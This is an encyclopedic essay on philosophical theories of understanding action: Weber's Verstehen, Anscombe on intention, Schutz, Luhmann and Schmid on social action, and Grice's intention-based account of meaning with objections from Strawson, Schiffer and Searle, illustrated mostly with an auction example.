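# Intentionalist and linguistic accounts of understanding action

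## What it means to understand an action

To understand an action is to know what someone is doing and why. Writers on the subject often call this *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding. Nineteenth-century German historians and philosophers made it the method of the human sciences, in contrast to the causal explanation of the natural sciences, and Max Weber then brought it into sociology. Writers have disagreed ever since about what a person grasps when he understands an action. According to intentionalist accounts, he grasps the agent's purpose and the beliefs that go with it. Intentionalists then try to explain the meaning of words by the purposes of the people who use them. According to linguistic accounts, shared language or communication comes first, or at least cannot be explained by prior intentions, and much of what we call an agent's purpose makes sense only against that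 background.

Suppose a man at an auction raises his arm. He may be stretching a stiff shoulder, trying to catch a friend's eye, or bidding for a clock. Someone who recorded only the path of his arm might be unable to tell which.

The stretch requires only a body. The wave requires another person. Many waves follow a local custom, but this one could work without any, because a raised arm is conspicuous and the friend may simply look. The bid requires an auctioneer, a sale, and a convention that whoever raises an arm offers the price last called. Without them, the man can still want the clock and raise his arm, but he cannot bid by doing so.

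All three are actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines an action as purposive behaviour aimed at some change in the world, including the agent's own body, so a stretch qualifies. If a muscle spasm sends the man's arm up, or a neighbour lifts his wrist, his arm moves but he does not act. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a famous puzzle about this difference: if I take away the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm, what remains? On a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common but contested, the puzzle calls for a missing ingredient, perhaps an intention or an act of will, that turns a mere movement into an action. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) defends the opposite reading, on which Wittgenstein gave the question to an imagined opponent and rejected it because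 it treats an action as a movement plus a further item of the same general sort.

If an action has a hidden ingredient, the onlooker at the auction sees an arm and infers the bid, but if it has none, he may see the bid as directly as he sees the arm. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens held something close to the second view. He argued in *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976) that we observe actions as immediately as we observe involuntary movements, and that describing either already involves interpretation.

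A shared rule does not seem to be what makes a movement an action. Giddens discusses the philosopher Richard Peters's view that signing a contract is an action because there are norms about contracts. He replies that a woman who merely writes with a pen is also doing something, though no norm about contracts is involved. The stretch at the auction supports the same conclusion. This does not settle the larger question of whether a creature with no shared rules at all could have purposes.

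### Purpose and meaning

The bidder's purpose is to own the clock, and he means by raising his arm that he offers, say, £200. Philosophers use the term "speaker's meaning" for what a person means by an utterance, or here a gesture, on a particular occasion. The gesture also has a meaning in the auction room regardless of who makes it, much as an English sentence has what philosophers call a "sentence meaning".

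In an ordinary bid, the bidder's purpose, what he means by his gesture, and what the gesture means under the rules of the room go together, but they can separate. An accomplice of the seller may raise his arm only to push up the price. He means an offer of £200, as an honest bidder would, but his purpose is different. A man who has misheard the auctioneer may mean to offer £200 when his gesture, under the rules, offers £300. A newcomer who waves to his friend at the wrong moment may appear to have bought a clock. He had a purpose in waving, and perhaps a message for his friend, but he did not mean to offer a price.

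The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people often do things in saying things. A bridegroom who says "With this ring I thee wed" is getting married, not describing something. Austin called what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or offering a price, an illocutionary act. He called what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as frightening or persuading someone, a perlocutionary effect. A bidder's offer is an illocutionary act, and if it discourages a rival, who then drops out, that is a perlocutionary effect.

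Giddens thought that these notions had done perhaps as much harm as good, because they suggest that meaning something in doing is the same as meaning something in saying. He counts an act as communicative when at least one of the agent's purposes is to convey something to others. Chopping wood is usually not communicative. A wedding vow is both an act and a message to the people present, and one can ask about each separately. So understanding the bid involves understanding both what the man is doing and what he is telling the auctioneer, while understanding the stretch involves only what he is doing.

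### Action under a description

The man in the third row raises his arm. In doing so, he bids for a clock, blocks the view of the woman behind him, and perhaps outbids his own brother, who is bidding by telephone. Does he do all of this intentionally?

Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein, gave the standard treatment of this problem in *Intention* (1957). She argued that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which he knows under the first description but not the second. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

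Anscombe proposed a test to sort the descriptions. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense where an answer gives the agent's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, uses everyday cases to distinguish this sense from two others. If someone is asked why they believe the cafeteria is serving chips, they give evidence, such as a sign that said so. If they are asked why the lights went out, they give a cause, such as a blown fuse. But if they are asked why a man left a lecture, they give his reason, such as needing coffee.

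Anscombe saw that it is not enough to say that we explain actions by reasons, not causes. Someone who knocked a cup off the table may explain that he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. Someone who killed a man may explain that the man had killed his father. Both answers mention something that came before the act, yet only the killer has given a reason for acting. She therefore asked when an agent can reject the question "Why?". He can do so by saying "I was not aware I was doing that", or by showing that the movement was involuntary. If he says "for no particular reason", he has accepted the question and answered that there is little to tell. The newcomer at the auction can reject the question of why he is bidding, because he did not know he was, but if asked why he is waving, he will say that he wants his friend to see him.

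*Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints Anscombe's best-known example. A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source with a slow and deadly poison. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the man about the poison and about his hope that better people will take power. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, its muscles contract, its shadow on a rockery looks like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

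If we keep asking the man at the pump "Why?", some descriptions of what he is doing fall into an order. He is moving his arm to pump, pumping to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the inhabitants. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention of the whole series. He also casts a shadow and makes the pump click, but these have no place in the order if he never noticed them. Anscombe held that these are all descriptions of one action.

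The steps in the auction are ordered in the same way. The man raises his arm to bid, and bids to get the clock. But raising an arm counts as bidding only because people accept a rule, whereas the steps at the pump depend on plumbing and poison and would hold even if nobody had ever agreed on anything. The dispute between intentionalist and linguistic accounts is largely about this difference.

In a variant of the pump case that troubled Anscombe, the man knows about the poison but says he did not care about it and was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her test the poisoning was not intentional. But can a man settle what his intentions are just by stating them? If so, an observer must always ask him; otherwise, something besides his word must count as evidence.

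Critics have also objected to the test as a definition. Anscombe explained the relevant "Why?" partly through knowledge without observation, the sort one has of the position of one's own limbs, and Speaks collects cases that do not fit. Someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may make them intentionally but not know he has done so until he checks. A person who deceives himself may act intentionally but be wrong about why. A dizzy man may know without looking that he is falling and why, although he is not falling intentionally. These cases seem to defeat the definition, but they do not undermine the point about descriptions. The carbon copy case illustrates that point, since the man knows that he is pressing hard but does not know that he is making ten copies.

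Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, meaning mental states whose content can be stated in a "that" clause, as when a bidder believes that the clock is French. In *Max Weber on Explanation of Human Actions*, Tharakan (1995) explains that the American philosopher John Searle separates an attitude's content from its mode, so that one person may believe what another merely hopes. Like intentions, these attitudes depend on how their content describes things. Oedipus believed that he was striking a stranger, but did not believe that he was striking his father.

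These explanations also depend on what the onlooker already knows. Giddens imagines a person who sees a soldier raise a stiff hand to his forehead and asks what the soldier is doing, or why. "That is how the British army salutes" may answer either question, if the person already knows what armies and soldiers are. Similarly, "He is bidding" explains nothing to someone who has never heard of an auction.

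### The three questions

The dispute over understanding runs together three questions:

- Can an agent have purposes without having a language?
- Can an observer know those purposes without the agent's saying anything?
- Do intentions explain linguistic meaning, or does the explanation run the other way?

A person can answer them in different combinations. Imagine an onlooker who is sure that the auctioneer's dog, asleep by the door, has purposes when it is awake. She may still doubt that watching the man in the third row could ever tell her whether he is stretching, waving or bidding. And she may hold that a raised arm offers a price because of the rules of the room, whatever any bidder has in mind. Her neighbour agrees about the dog, but thinks that watching is enough if one watches for long enough: the man raises his arm only while the clock is on sale, stops when the price gets high,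 and pays if he wins. The neighbour may add that the rules of the room themselves grew out of people's efforts to get others to recognise what they wanted. Someone else might deny purposes to the dog, and yet find the man's purposes plain, because the man is a speaker and she knows the practice he is taking part in. (A bid is an awkward example of silence, admittedly. It is a way of telling the auctioneer something, even if the bidder never opens his mouth.)

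Giddens held one of these mixed positions. By his definition, an agent acts purposively if it uses what it knows to produce a result, so much animal behaviour is purposive. He thought it was harder to say where purpose begins and ends in animals than in people, because people reveal what they know in what they say, while an observer has to infer what animals know. Yet he also insisted that the meaning of shared symbols comes before what any speaker means by them.

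The answers partly depend on each other. Anyone who says that purposes require a language will find it hard to explain all linguistic meaning by purposes, since the explanation would already assume language. But someone who accepts that creatures without language have purposes can still think that no collection of such purposes would make up a language.

The main accounts focus on different questions. Weber held that an observer understands an action by the sense its agent gives it. The British philosopher Paul Grice was concerned mainly with linguistic meaning, which he explained by speakers' intentions. Peter Winch, who drew on Wittgenstein, held that purposes depend on shared rules. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that reaching understanding with someone is not a kind of purposive action. The labels "intentionalist" and "linguistic" are rough, though. Giddens, writing before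 Habermas's main work on the subject appeared, placed him among those who identify acts by their purposes. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that a creature without language could have beliefs, and gave neither belief nor linguistic meaning priority over the other. Daniel Dennett, also American, did not require language. He held that something has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

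## Weber: an action is understood by the sense its agent gives it

Max Weber tried to give sociology a set of exact terms at the opening of *Economy and Society*, published in 1921, the year after his death. According to Weber's *Definition of Sociology* (1994), an English version of those pages, behaviour is action when the person behaving attaches a "subjective meaning" (*Sinn*, or sense) to it. Action can be purely inward, and it can consist in holding back or putting up with something. It is social if its sense takes account of other people's behaviour and this affects its course. For Weber, sociology tries to understand social action and so explain its course and effects causally.

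By these definitions, the man who stretches his shoulder at the auction acts, but not socially. He acts socially when he bids, and also when he keeps his arm down because he expects a rival to bid higher, even though he makes no visible movement.

Weber had defined some of these terms earlier, in *Ueber einige Kategorien der verstehenden Soziologie* (1913), an essay on the categories of interpretive sociology. There he used *Gemeinschaftshandeln*, "communal action", for what he later called social action, although it requires no community. He also wrote much more there about what people expect of each other. Almost half the essay concerns *Einverständnis*, or consensus, as the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid notes in *Consensus* (2009). Weber left it out of the basic concepts of 1921, and his critics have mostly judged him by those.

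### Sense without a definition

Weber first distinguishes three kinds of sense. The first is the actual sense that a particular person gives his action in a particular case. The second is the average or approximate sense that a number of people give theirs. The third is the sense that a theorist attributes to an imaginary agent in a "pure type" of action, as an economist does when he supposes that a trader wants only profit. Weber adds that none of these is a "correct" or "true" sense. Historians and sociologists, unlike lawyers, logicians and moral philosophers, do not look for a correct sense.

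A lawyer may decide that, under the conditions of sale, the newcomer who waved to his friend bought a clock, but Weber's sociologist records that he waved to a friend.

Weber tells sociologists whose sense to look for and what not to confuse it with, but he never says what a sense is. It cannot simply be a purpose, because he also finds sense in an outburst of anger, though he admits that calling such a sense "intended" stretches ordinary usage. In *A cognitive approach to Max Weber's "comprehensional sociology"*, the legal sociologist Edoardo Fittipaldi (2026) proposes that a sense is any thought or emotion in a person's consciousness that causally affects what she does. He concedes that Weber would have rejected this. Weber denied that the sense of a sum someone works out is "psychic".

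If two clerks work out that 2 × 2 = 4, there are two episodes of thinking but apparently only one piece of arithmetic. Fittipaldi replies that the clerks just have two very similar thoughts. That may be right, but neither clerk decides what the sum means. Weber thought we understand mathematical reasoning more completely than anything else people do, yet it is hard to see how the agent could give such reasoning its sense.

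Another difficulty is that Weber believed people mostly act from impulse or habit, only half aware, or unaware, of the sense of what they are doing. He advised sociologists to reason as if people acted with a clear sense in mind and then to note how far the facts depart from this. Fittipaldi objects that where no thought or feeling caused the behaviour, this amounts to inventing a thought or feeling. He suggests interviewing people about such behaviour and then checking whether the motives they come up with predict what they do next time.

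Weber would not have taken the interviews at face value either. He held that a person's conscious motives can hide the real ones even from himself, so honest self-examination has only "relative value". Anscombe's man at the pump therefore cannot settle what he was doing by saying that he was only doing his job. But if the agent can be wrong about the sense of his own action, Weber needed to explain "the sense the agent gives it" more fully than he did.

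### From seeing an act to explaining it

Weber distinguishes two ways of understanding an act. In direct understanding, we see what someone is doing, such as chopping wood, reaching for a doorknob to shut a door, or aiming a gun at an animal. We also understand a spoken sentence or an angry face directly. In explanatory understanding, we grasp the motive by placing the act in a wider context. The person chopping wood may be working for a wage, stocking up on firewood, enjoying the exercise, or working off a fit of rage. A man aiming a gun may be obeying an order in a firing squad, fighting an enemy, or taking revenge.

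We can understand an action without feeling what the agent feels. Weber quotes the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. Imagining ourselves in another's place helps, but we can also follow reasoning we would never use and recognise passions stronger than our own. When someone's ultimate values are too foreign, the sociologist may have to accept them as given and work out what follows from them.

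Weber thought the easiest conduct to understand is the choice of suitable means to an end, and he compared other conduct against it. In 1866, Helmuth von Moltke commanded the Prussian army against the Austrians under Ludwig von Benedek. To explain the campaign, Weber would first ask what each general would have done if he had known everything about both armies and made no mistakes. He would then compare this with what each did, and attribute the differences to bad information, errors of strategy, temperament, or aims unrelated to strategy. He would explain a panic on the stock exchange the same way. Weber called such a constructed course of action an "ideal type", and insisted that using one did not imply a belief that people are mostly rational.

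Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who translated these pages into English, still had some doubts. In his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), he saw a marked tendency in Weber to divide conduct into the rational and the irrational. The yardstick can also mislead in practice, because it measures only deviations from the best way to reach an end that the observer has assumed. If a man pays £500 for a £200 clock because it belonged to his grandmother, an observer who assumes he wanted a good price will think he got carried away.

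For this reason Weber required an interpretation to have causal adequacy as well as adequacy of sense. It has adequacy of sense if its parts fit together in a way that we recognise as typical, given our habits of thought and feeling. It has causal adequacy if experience shows that events probably do run that way. In Weber's example of a sum, the correct solution is adequate in sense, while causal adequacy concerns how often people actually get the sum right or wrong. A regularity that makes no sense to us remains an incomprehensible statistic, however exactly it is measured. Even an interpretation that makes perfect sense explains nothing unless people tend to behave that way.

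Gresham's Law passes both tests. When two kinds of coin have the same face value but one contains more valuable metal, people spend the worse coin and keep the better. We would expect them to do this, and statistics show the better coins disappearing from circulation. A theory held by Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity, is harder to test. He thought that the Greek victories over the Persians at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea had shaped Greek culture, and so the West's. According to Weber, the only direct check is how the Persians behaved where they won, such as in Jerusalem and Egypt. Often a historian can only imagine the chain of motives without one of its links and ask what would have happened, a procedure that Weber called dangerous and uncertain.

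Some philosophers say that a motive cannot be a cause, because a motive is part of what makes an action the action it is, whereas a cause must be distinct from its effect. Tharakan tries to reconcile Weber with them by arguing that Weber meant a cause inherent in the action, not an earlier event that produces it. This fits Weber's text poorly. Weber explained causal adequacy as the probability that one event, "overt or subjective", will be followed or accompanied by another, which sounds like an ordinary relation between separate things. He seems to have thought, as Davidson did after him, that a motive can both make sense of an act and bring it about. Winch later objected that statistics are the wrong kind of check on an interpretation.

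### Four types of action

Weber sorted actions into four types by what drives them. Four people at the auction might all bid £300 for the same clock. A dealer's bid is purposively rational (*zweckrational*) if he knows that he can sell the clock for £400 and has allowed for the cost of repairs and for what his rivals are likely to do. A parishioner's bid is value-rational (*wertrational*) if she makes it because the clock came from her church and she believes that it must go back there, whatever this costs her and however poor her chances. Another man's bid is affective if he makes it because he cannot bear to lose to the person who has just smirked at him. An old collector's bid is traditional if he raises his arm at every sale out of habit.

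The boundaries between these types are not always clear. Fittipaldi asks where to place someone who saves money to repay a debt that the law no longer enforces and the creditor has forgotten. She calculates as the dealer does, but her reason resembles the parishioner's. Parsons thought the two rational types differ mainly in whether an agent serves a single absolute value regardless of what she sacrifices or weighs several values against each other. He regarded the affective and traditional types as leftover categories that Weber had never properly analysed. Weber placed much traditional behaviour on the border between action and mere reaction, so it is doubtful whether the old collector is acting at all.

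Weber also does not treat the types as equal. Schmid argues that Weber allowed for all four but modelled action in general on the dealer. In the 1913 essay, Weber treats conduct towards others that follows duty alone, with no thought of what they will do, only as a limiting case.

### Where social action begins

In the 1913 essay, Weber gives the example of two cyclists who collide by accident. He says that the collision is not communal action, but that their attempts to avoid each other are, and so is the brawl or the negotiation over damages that may follow. He uses the example again in 1921, comparing the collision to an event in nature. Bodily contact is therefore not enough to make behaviour social, and speech is not necessary, since the cyclists who swerve have said nothing.

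Social action also doesn't require two participants who are aware of each other. Schmid imagines a mugger creeping up on a man who believes he is alone on the planet. The mugger acts socially, though nothing about the scene is communal. Fittipaldi asks whether a woman also acts socially if she mistakes a stone that has hit her for a living thing and smashes it in revenge. Weber never said whether the other party has to be real. Schmid adds a condition that seems sensible, that the agent must at least take the other to be an agent. Weber would have allowed exceptions even to this, since he remarked that there is a gradual transition from action towards a person to cases where the other, such as an infant, counts merely as an object.

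Weber used the term "social relation" for mutual conduct. It too can rest on a mistake. Fittipaldi describes a driver from the Continent who has just left the ferry and meets a local driver on a narrow British road. She forgets where she is and keeps to the right, expecting him to do the same. He keeps to the left, and they crash. Each driver took account of the other and gave a clear sense to his or her own action. To explain the crash, we have to know both senses and that the drivers had learned different rules.

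### What the account can do

The cyclists and the mugger are among the best arguments for Weber's account, which explains the mugger and a man chopping wood alone as readily as it explains a conversation. If understanding an action meant understanding what someone was communicating, an observer would have nothing to understand in the woodchopper and would badly misunderstand the mugger, whose plan depends on his victim understanding nothing. Weber's demand for causal evidence also guards against interpreters' tendency to stop looking once they have found a story that fits.

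Weber also denied that, for sociology, there is any collective personality that acts. When we say that a state declared war, we are describing what many individuals did. He still took the idea of the state seriously, because officials and citizens believe that the state exists, or ought to, and that its laws are valid, and they act on these beliefs, often with enormous effect. He warned against confusing this method with political individualism. Sociologists would have to explain a socialist economy in the same way, by asking what leads its officials and members to keep it going.

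Weber treated artefacts similarly. He wrote that a machine is unintelligible unless we know people's purpose in making or using it.

Citizens who believe that a law is valid must share some idea of what a law is. Weber's account of the state describes the effects of such ideas but does not explain how people come to share them.

### Schutz: when does an action have a sense?

Alfred Schutz, who studied Edmund Husserl's philosophy of consciousness, took up these problems in *Der sinnhafte Aufbau der sozialen Welt* (1932), translated as *The Phenomenology of the Social World*. He accepted Weber's aim of understanding an action by the sense its agent gives it, but thought Weber had not analysed his central concept.

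To say that an agent "attaches" a sense to his behaviour suggests that the behaviour comes first and the sense is added afterwards. Schutz held that experience acquires a sense only when we stop being absorbed in what we are doing, look back and pick out a stretch of it. But an action can have a sense while it is still going on, he argued, because the agent has already imagined it as finished. The bidder pictures himself having bought the clock, and this projected act guides what he does. It also settles what belongs to the action. His walk to the saleroom, his choice of seat and his raised arm are one action if he planned them as one, so an onlooker who sees only the raised arm cannot see where the action began.

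Schutz used this to divide Weber's idea of a motive in two. Suppose a man commits murder for money. Getting the money is his "in-order-to" motive, which refers to the future he projected. If we say instead that he became a murderer because he fell in with bad company, we give a "because" motive, which refers to his past. The word "because" does not reliably mark the second kind, since "because he wanted the money" only restates his in-order-to motive. While he acts, the murderer is aware of his project but not of the past that led him to it. He can see that past only by looking back, much as an observer would. This explains better than Weber did how people can know what they are trying to do and yet be poor judges of why they are the sort of person to do it.

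Schutz also objected to Weber's account of direct understanding, in which we simply see that a man is shutting a door or aiming a gun. The man with his hand on the doorknob may be holding it steady to repair it, and the hunter may only be watching the animal through his sights. Anyone who says "he is aiming" has already interpreted a movement using a scheme of typical actions, most of which he has learned from other people. Schutz concluded that an observer can get ever closer to the sense an action has for its agent but never quite reach it.

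Weber could have accepted much of this. He never claimed that direct understanding was infallible, and he made adequacy of sense depend on "our habitual modes of thought", which sound like a shared scheme. The objection is more serious for the order of his method, because if observers start from typical senses that they share with others, they do not first identify the sense one man gives his action and then generalise. But a shared scheme need not be a language, since someone may recognise the act of reaching for a doorknob mainly because he has hands and has used doors. Schutz also still traced sense back to the individual's consciousness.

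### Luhmann: sense without a subject

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann broke that last connection. His essay "Sinn als Grundbegriff der Soziologie" ("Sense as the basic concept of sociology") appeared in 1971 in a volume in which he and Habermas argued against each other. Luhmann kept sense as the basic concept and defined it, which Weber had not done. On his account, something has sense when it stands out as actual against other possibilities, which remain in view even as we settle on one. The man's raised arm makes sense as a bid because he could have kept it down, someone else might go higher, and the auctioneer might pass him over.

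Luhmann refused to define sense as something that a subject has or gives. He argued that we pick out a subject as one thing among other possible things, so the idea of a subject presupposes sense. Social systems such as markets, courts and conversations work with sense as much as minds do. This view is attractive because an auction seems to have a sense that no bidder gave it, and Weber could explain that sense only through the beliefs of the people in the room.

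The drawback became clear when Luhmann developed the idea in *Social Systems* (1984). He now separated communication from consciousness so sharply that neither could be derived from the other, and he described people in conversation as "black boxes" who never see into each other. Schmid mentions a textbook illustration, a doctor whose thoughts wander while he talks to a patient. Schmid replies that such things happen but that it is absurd to treat them as the normal case, since people usually assume that they say what they think. He adds that Luhmann himself, writing about classrooms, had to admit some "congruence" between what pupils think and what happens in the lesson.

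This criticism applies more to the 1984 separation than to the 1971 definition, since one could accept the definition and still hold that thoughts and messages often match. But even the 1971 definition does not help the onlooker at the auction much. She learns from it that the raised arm is one possibility among several, but she wants to know which of them the man had in mind.

### Was Weber's agent alone?

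Weber's critics often say that he modelled action on a solitary person who pursues his own ends and treats other people as part of the surroundings. This criticism has some basis in the 1913 essay, where he says that it seems at first to make no difference in principle whether an agent relies on expectations about natural events or about other people. But he adds that an agent can expect other people, unlike natural events, to act on a sense of their own, and that he can make an agreement with them and expect them to keep it.

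This makes prediction easier when only one person is doing it, as when a mugger knows that his victim likes an evening walk, but harder when both are. Suppose the two cyclists see each other coming in a narrow lane. Each wants to take the side that the other leaves free, so each must predict the other, who is trying to predict him. Schmid gives the example of a broken-off telephone call, in which each person should wait if the other is going to ring back, and ring if the other is going to wait. Neither person can decide what to do by calculation alone, a problem Parsons called "double contingency".

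Schmid finds no proof that Weber saw the full extent of the problem, but Weber came close. He wrote in the 1913 essay that an order would be absolutely unstable if people acted only on what they expected others to do. His immediate answer was that people feel bound by the order, and that the more they regard it as binding on themselves, the better founded expectations are. Schmid presents agreement as Weber's next thought, but in the German the passage on agreement comes several pages earlier, in a general discussion of communal action.

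Weber thought that a rule can guide people's actions even when they break it. A card cheat still takes part in the game, because he counts on the others to keep to its rules. A thief who hides his theft shows that he is taking the law into account. A man who fights a duel in secret responds to the code of honour by fighting and to the law by concealing the duel.

Two people who reach an agreement must already be dealing with each other and must count on its being kept, so agreement cannot be what first makes people feel bound. They rely on consensus, which, as Schmid quotes the definition, exists when a person can realistically expect others to treat his expectations as "valid" for their own behaviour, although they have made no explicit agreement. Weber denied that this was a tacit agreement. He regarded a common language as a case of the same kind, because people speak expecting others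 to grasp what they mean, as if they had agreed on rules of grammar.

So the charge that Weber ignored shared norms is false, and even Habermas, who pressed it hardest, found an "unofficial" Weber in this essay. A better criticism is that Weber described consensus without showing how an agent like his could arrive at it. Schmid traces this problem to two senses of the word "expect". If a climber expects a branch to hold and it breaks, he was wrong, but if he expects his partner to hold his rope and the partner lets go, the partner has failed him. Weber's agents expect things of others in the first sense when they calculate and in the second when they act on consensus. He used one word for both and defined consensus by the chance that people will comply, whatever their motives.

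Schmid believes that Weber's theory can be repaired without starting from language. He thinks Weber's mistake was to allow agents only individual goals. Someone who has a goal must expect himself to take steps to achieve it. If two people share a goal, each can expect this of the other and be let down if the other fails to do it. Schmid cites work in child psychology suggesting that infants share intentions before they can speak. He admits that he assumes creatures without language can pursue goals, which is one of the points in dispute.

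The proposal works well for climbers on a rope but is less convincing for two rivals bidding for the same clock. Each counts on the other to pay if he wins, and would feel wronged if he did not, but they have no common goal for the clock. Both may want a fair auction, but they can have that goal only because they already know what an auction is and what bidding commits them to.

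## Grice and his successors: linguistic meaning explained by speakers' intentions

Weber thought that people who share a language speak expecting others to understand what they mean, but he never explained what it is to mean something. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, tried to explain this using little more than speakers' intentions. If his account works, an intentionalist can start with agents who have purposes, as Weber did, and use their intentions to explain language. Harris, in *Speaker Reference and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this programme intention-based semantics and says it aims to show that our best theories of meaning reduce to facts about people's mental lives.

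### Natural and non-natural meaning

Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from non-natural meaning, as when three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles, but the rings still meant that the bus was full even if the conductor had miscounted the passengers. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by the spots. At the auction, a bidder's trembling hand may mean in the natural sense that he is nervous, while his raised hand means in the non-natural sense that he offers £200.

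Grice avoided calling non-natural meaning "conventional" because he thought some gestures have it without any convention. This left him free to explain conventions in terms of meaning later.

Grice first rejected a theory that he attributed, roughly, to the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, on which a sign means whatever it tends to make people believe. When people see a man put on a tail coat, many conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean that he is going to a dance in the way a sentence could. One could reply that the tendency has to come from the sign's use in communication, but then the theory assumes what it was meant to explain. The theory also deals only with what a sign usually means, and Grice was inclined to think that what a speaker means on a particular occasion is more basic.

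### Three intentions

Grice developed his analysis by adding a condition each time he found a counterexample to the previous version. Suppose I leave another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him. I intend to produce a belief, but I do not mean by the handkerchief that its owner is the murderer. Grice therefore also required the speaker to intend the audience to recognise the intention to produce a belief.

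Intending someone to believe something, and intending them to recognize that intention, is still not enough for meaning. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to see that he intends this. He openly lets her know that John is dead but doesn't tell her so, because she needs only to look at the head. Similarly, a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help, but doesn't tell her anything.

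In Grice's next example, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. But if the man draws the same scene, Mr X has no reason to suspect anything until he realises that the man is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling. Grice says that the man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph, because the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention has to help produce the belief.

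Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, restated the analysis as three intentions. A speaker means something by an utterance, which may be a gesture, if she intends:

1. to produce a certain response in an audience;
2. that the audience recognise this first intention;
3. that this recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for the response.

The response a speaker intends to produce can be an action. Grice imagines getting a greedy man out of a room by throwing a pound note out of the window. The man leaves because he wants the money, so throwing the note means nothing. If Grice points to the door instead, he relies on the man to recognize that Grice wants him to leave, and the gesture means something.

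A deliberate frown looks like a counterexample to Grice's account. It might convince an onlooker that I am displeased whether or not he knows that I am frowning on purpose, so his recognition of my intention seems unnecessary. Grice replied by imagining an onlooker who knows that the frown is deliberate but does not think I am trying to convey displeasure, perhaps because he thinks I am rehearsing a play. This onlooker would have little reason to believe I was displeased.

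The third clause requires the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention to be a reason for the response, because recognition could otherwise merely cause it. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a special grunt is meant to make him blush. Grice thought that the grunt does not mean anything, because the recognition causes the blush without giving the person a reason for it. On this account, understanding what someone means is seeing what response he is inviting.

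A speaker usually has further aims, which the analysis leaves out. The seller's accomplice hopes to push up the price, but he does not mean this by his bid, because he does not rely on anyone recognising this hope and would rather nobody did.

Few people are aware of having such complicated intentions when they talk. Grice said he did not want to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". We usually work out what a speaker intends as we work out any other intention, from the situation and what else the person is doing. Someone who shouts "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump, and a man who puts a cigarette in his mouth and then reaches into his pocket is probably looking for a light. Understanding speech is then one case of understanding action. But Grice added that we normally take speakers to intend what people generally convey by their words.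 An observer who relies on that evidence must already know the general usage, even if the speaker's intention determines whether the interpretation is correct.

### Planted evidence

Strawson found a case that satisfies all three clauses without being communication. In a concrete version of his abstract description, Anna wants Ben to believe that a clock is a fake. She fits a modern screw where he is bound to see it, knowing that he is secretly watching her. Ben does not know that she knows. Because he saw her fit the screw, he does not take it as evidence about the clock. But he sees that Anna wants him to think the clock is a fake, and he trusts her not to want this unless it is true. So he comes to believe it, as she planned.

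Anna intended Ben to believe that the clock was a fake, to recognise that intention, and to treat his recognition as a reason for the belief. But she has not told him that the clock is a fake, because he thinks he has caught her out. Strawson proposed a fourth clause, that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise her second intention. He rightly suspected that even this might not be enough. Anna could conceal her intentions one level further up, and she could do the same again if we added a fifth clause. If a speaker needed an endless series of intentions to mean anything, she could not mean even something as simple as "good morning".

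In *Meaning* (1972), the American philosopher Stephen Schiffer tried to stop the regress by requiring what he called mutual knowledge. Two people mutually know something if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. If they sit facing each other across a table with a candle on it, they mutually know that the candle is there. Anna and Ben do not mutually know that Ben is watching, because he does not know that she knows.

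The series is still endless, but it now consists of things that two people are in a position to know, and they need not think each one through. Bennett (1973), in *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy*, reports an argument by James Cargile that after about the fourth step it is no longer a serious question whether the statements are true. Bennett preferred a negative condition from a later paper by Grice. The hearer must not believe that the speaker is relying on one way of getting the message across while expecting him to think that she is relying on another. This condition excludes Anna's trick without requiring anyone to have infinitely many thoughts, so it seems the better repair, at least for the cases that caused the trouble.

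Communication may require more than being open about one's aims. Habermas later objected that a speaker can get a hearer to recognise what she wants without coming to an understanding with him.

### The captured soldier

John Searle raised another objection in *What is a speech act?* (1965). He imagined an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who wants them to take him for a German officer and let him go. The only German he knows is a line of poetry from school, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" ("Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?"). He recites it, hoping that the Italians know too little German to see through him and will think he is telling them that he is a German officer. The soldier satisfies Grice's clauses, but Searle denied that he means "I am a German officer".

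Searle concluded that meaning is a matter of convention as well as intention. A speaker who uses words literally must intend the hearer to recognise his intention through the rules for those words.

Bennett doubted that the soldier could have the intention that Searle gives him, because he saw little reason for the soldier to expect the Italians to guess that the line means "I am a German officer". If they guess this because they already take him for a German officer, his words are not what convinces them. They might also conclude that he is German simply because he is speaking German. But then he resembles someone in another of Searle's examples, who tries to pass for French by speaking French and dressing in the French manner. That person would not want his audience to recognise his intention.

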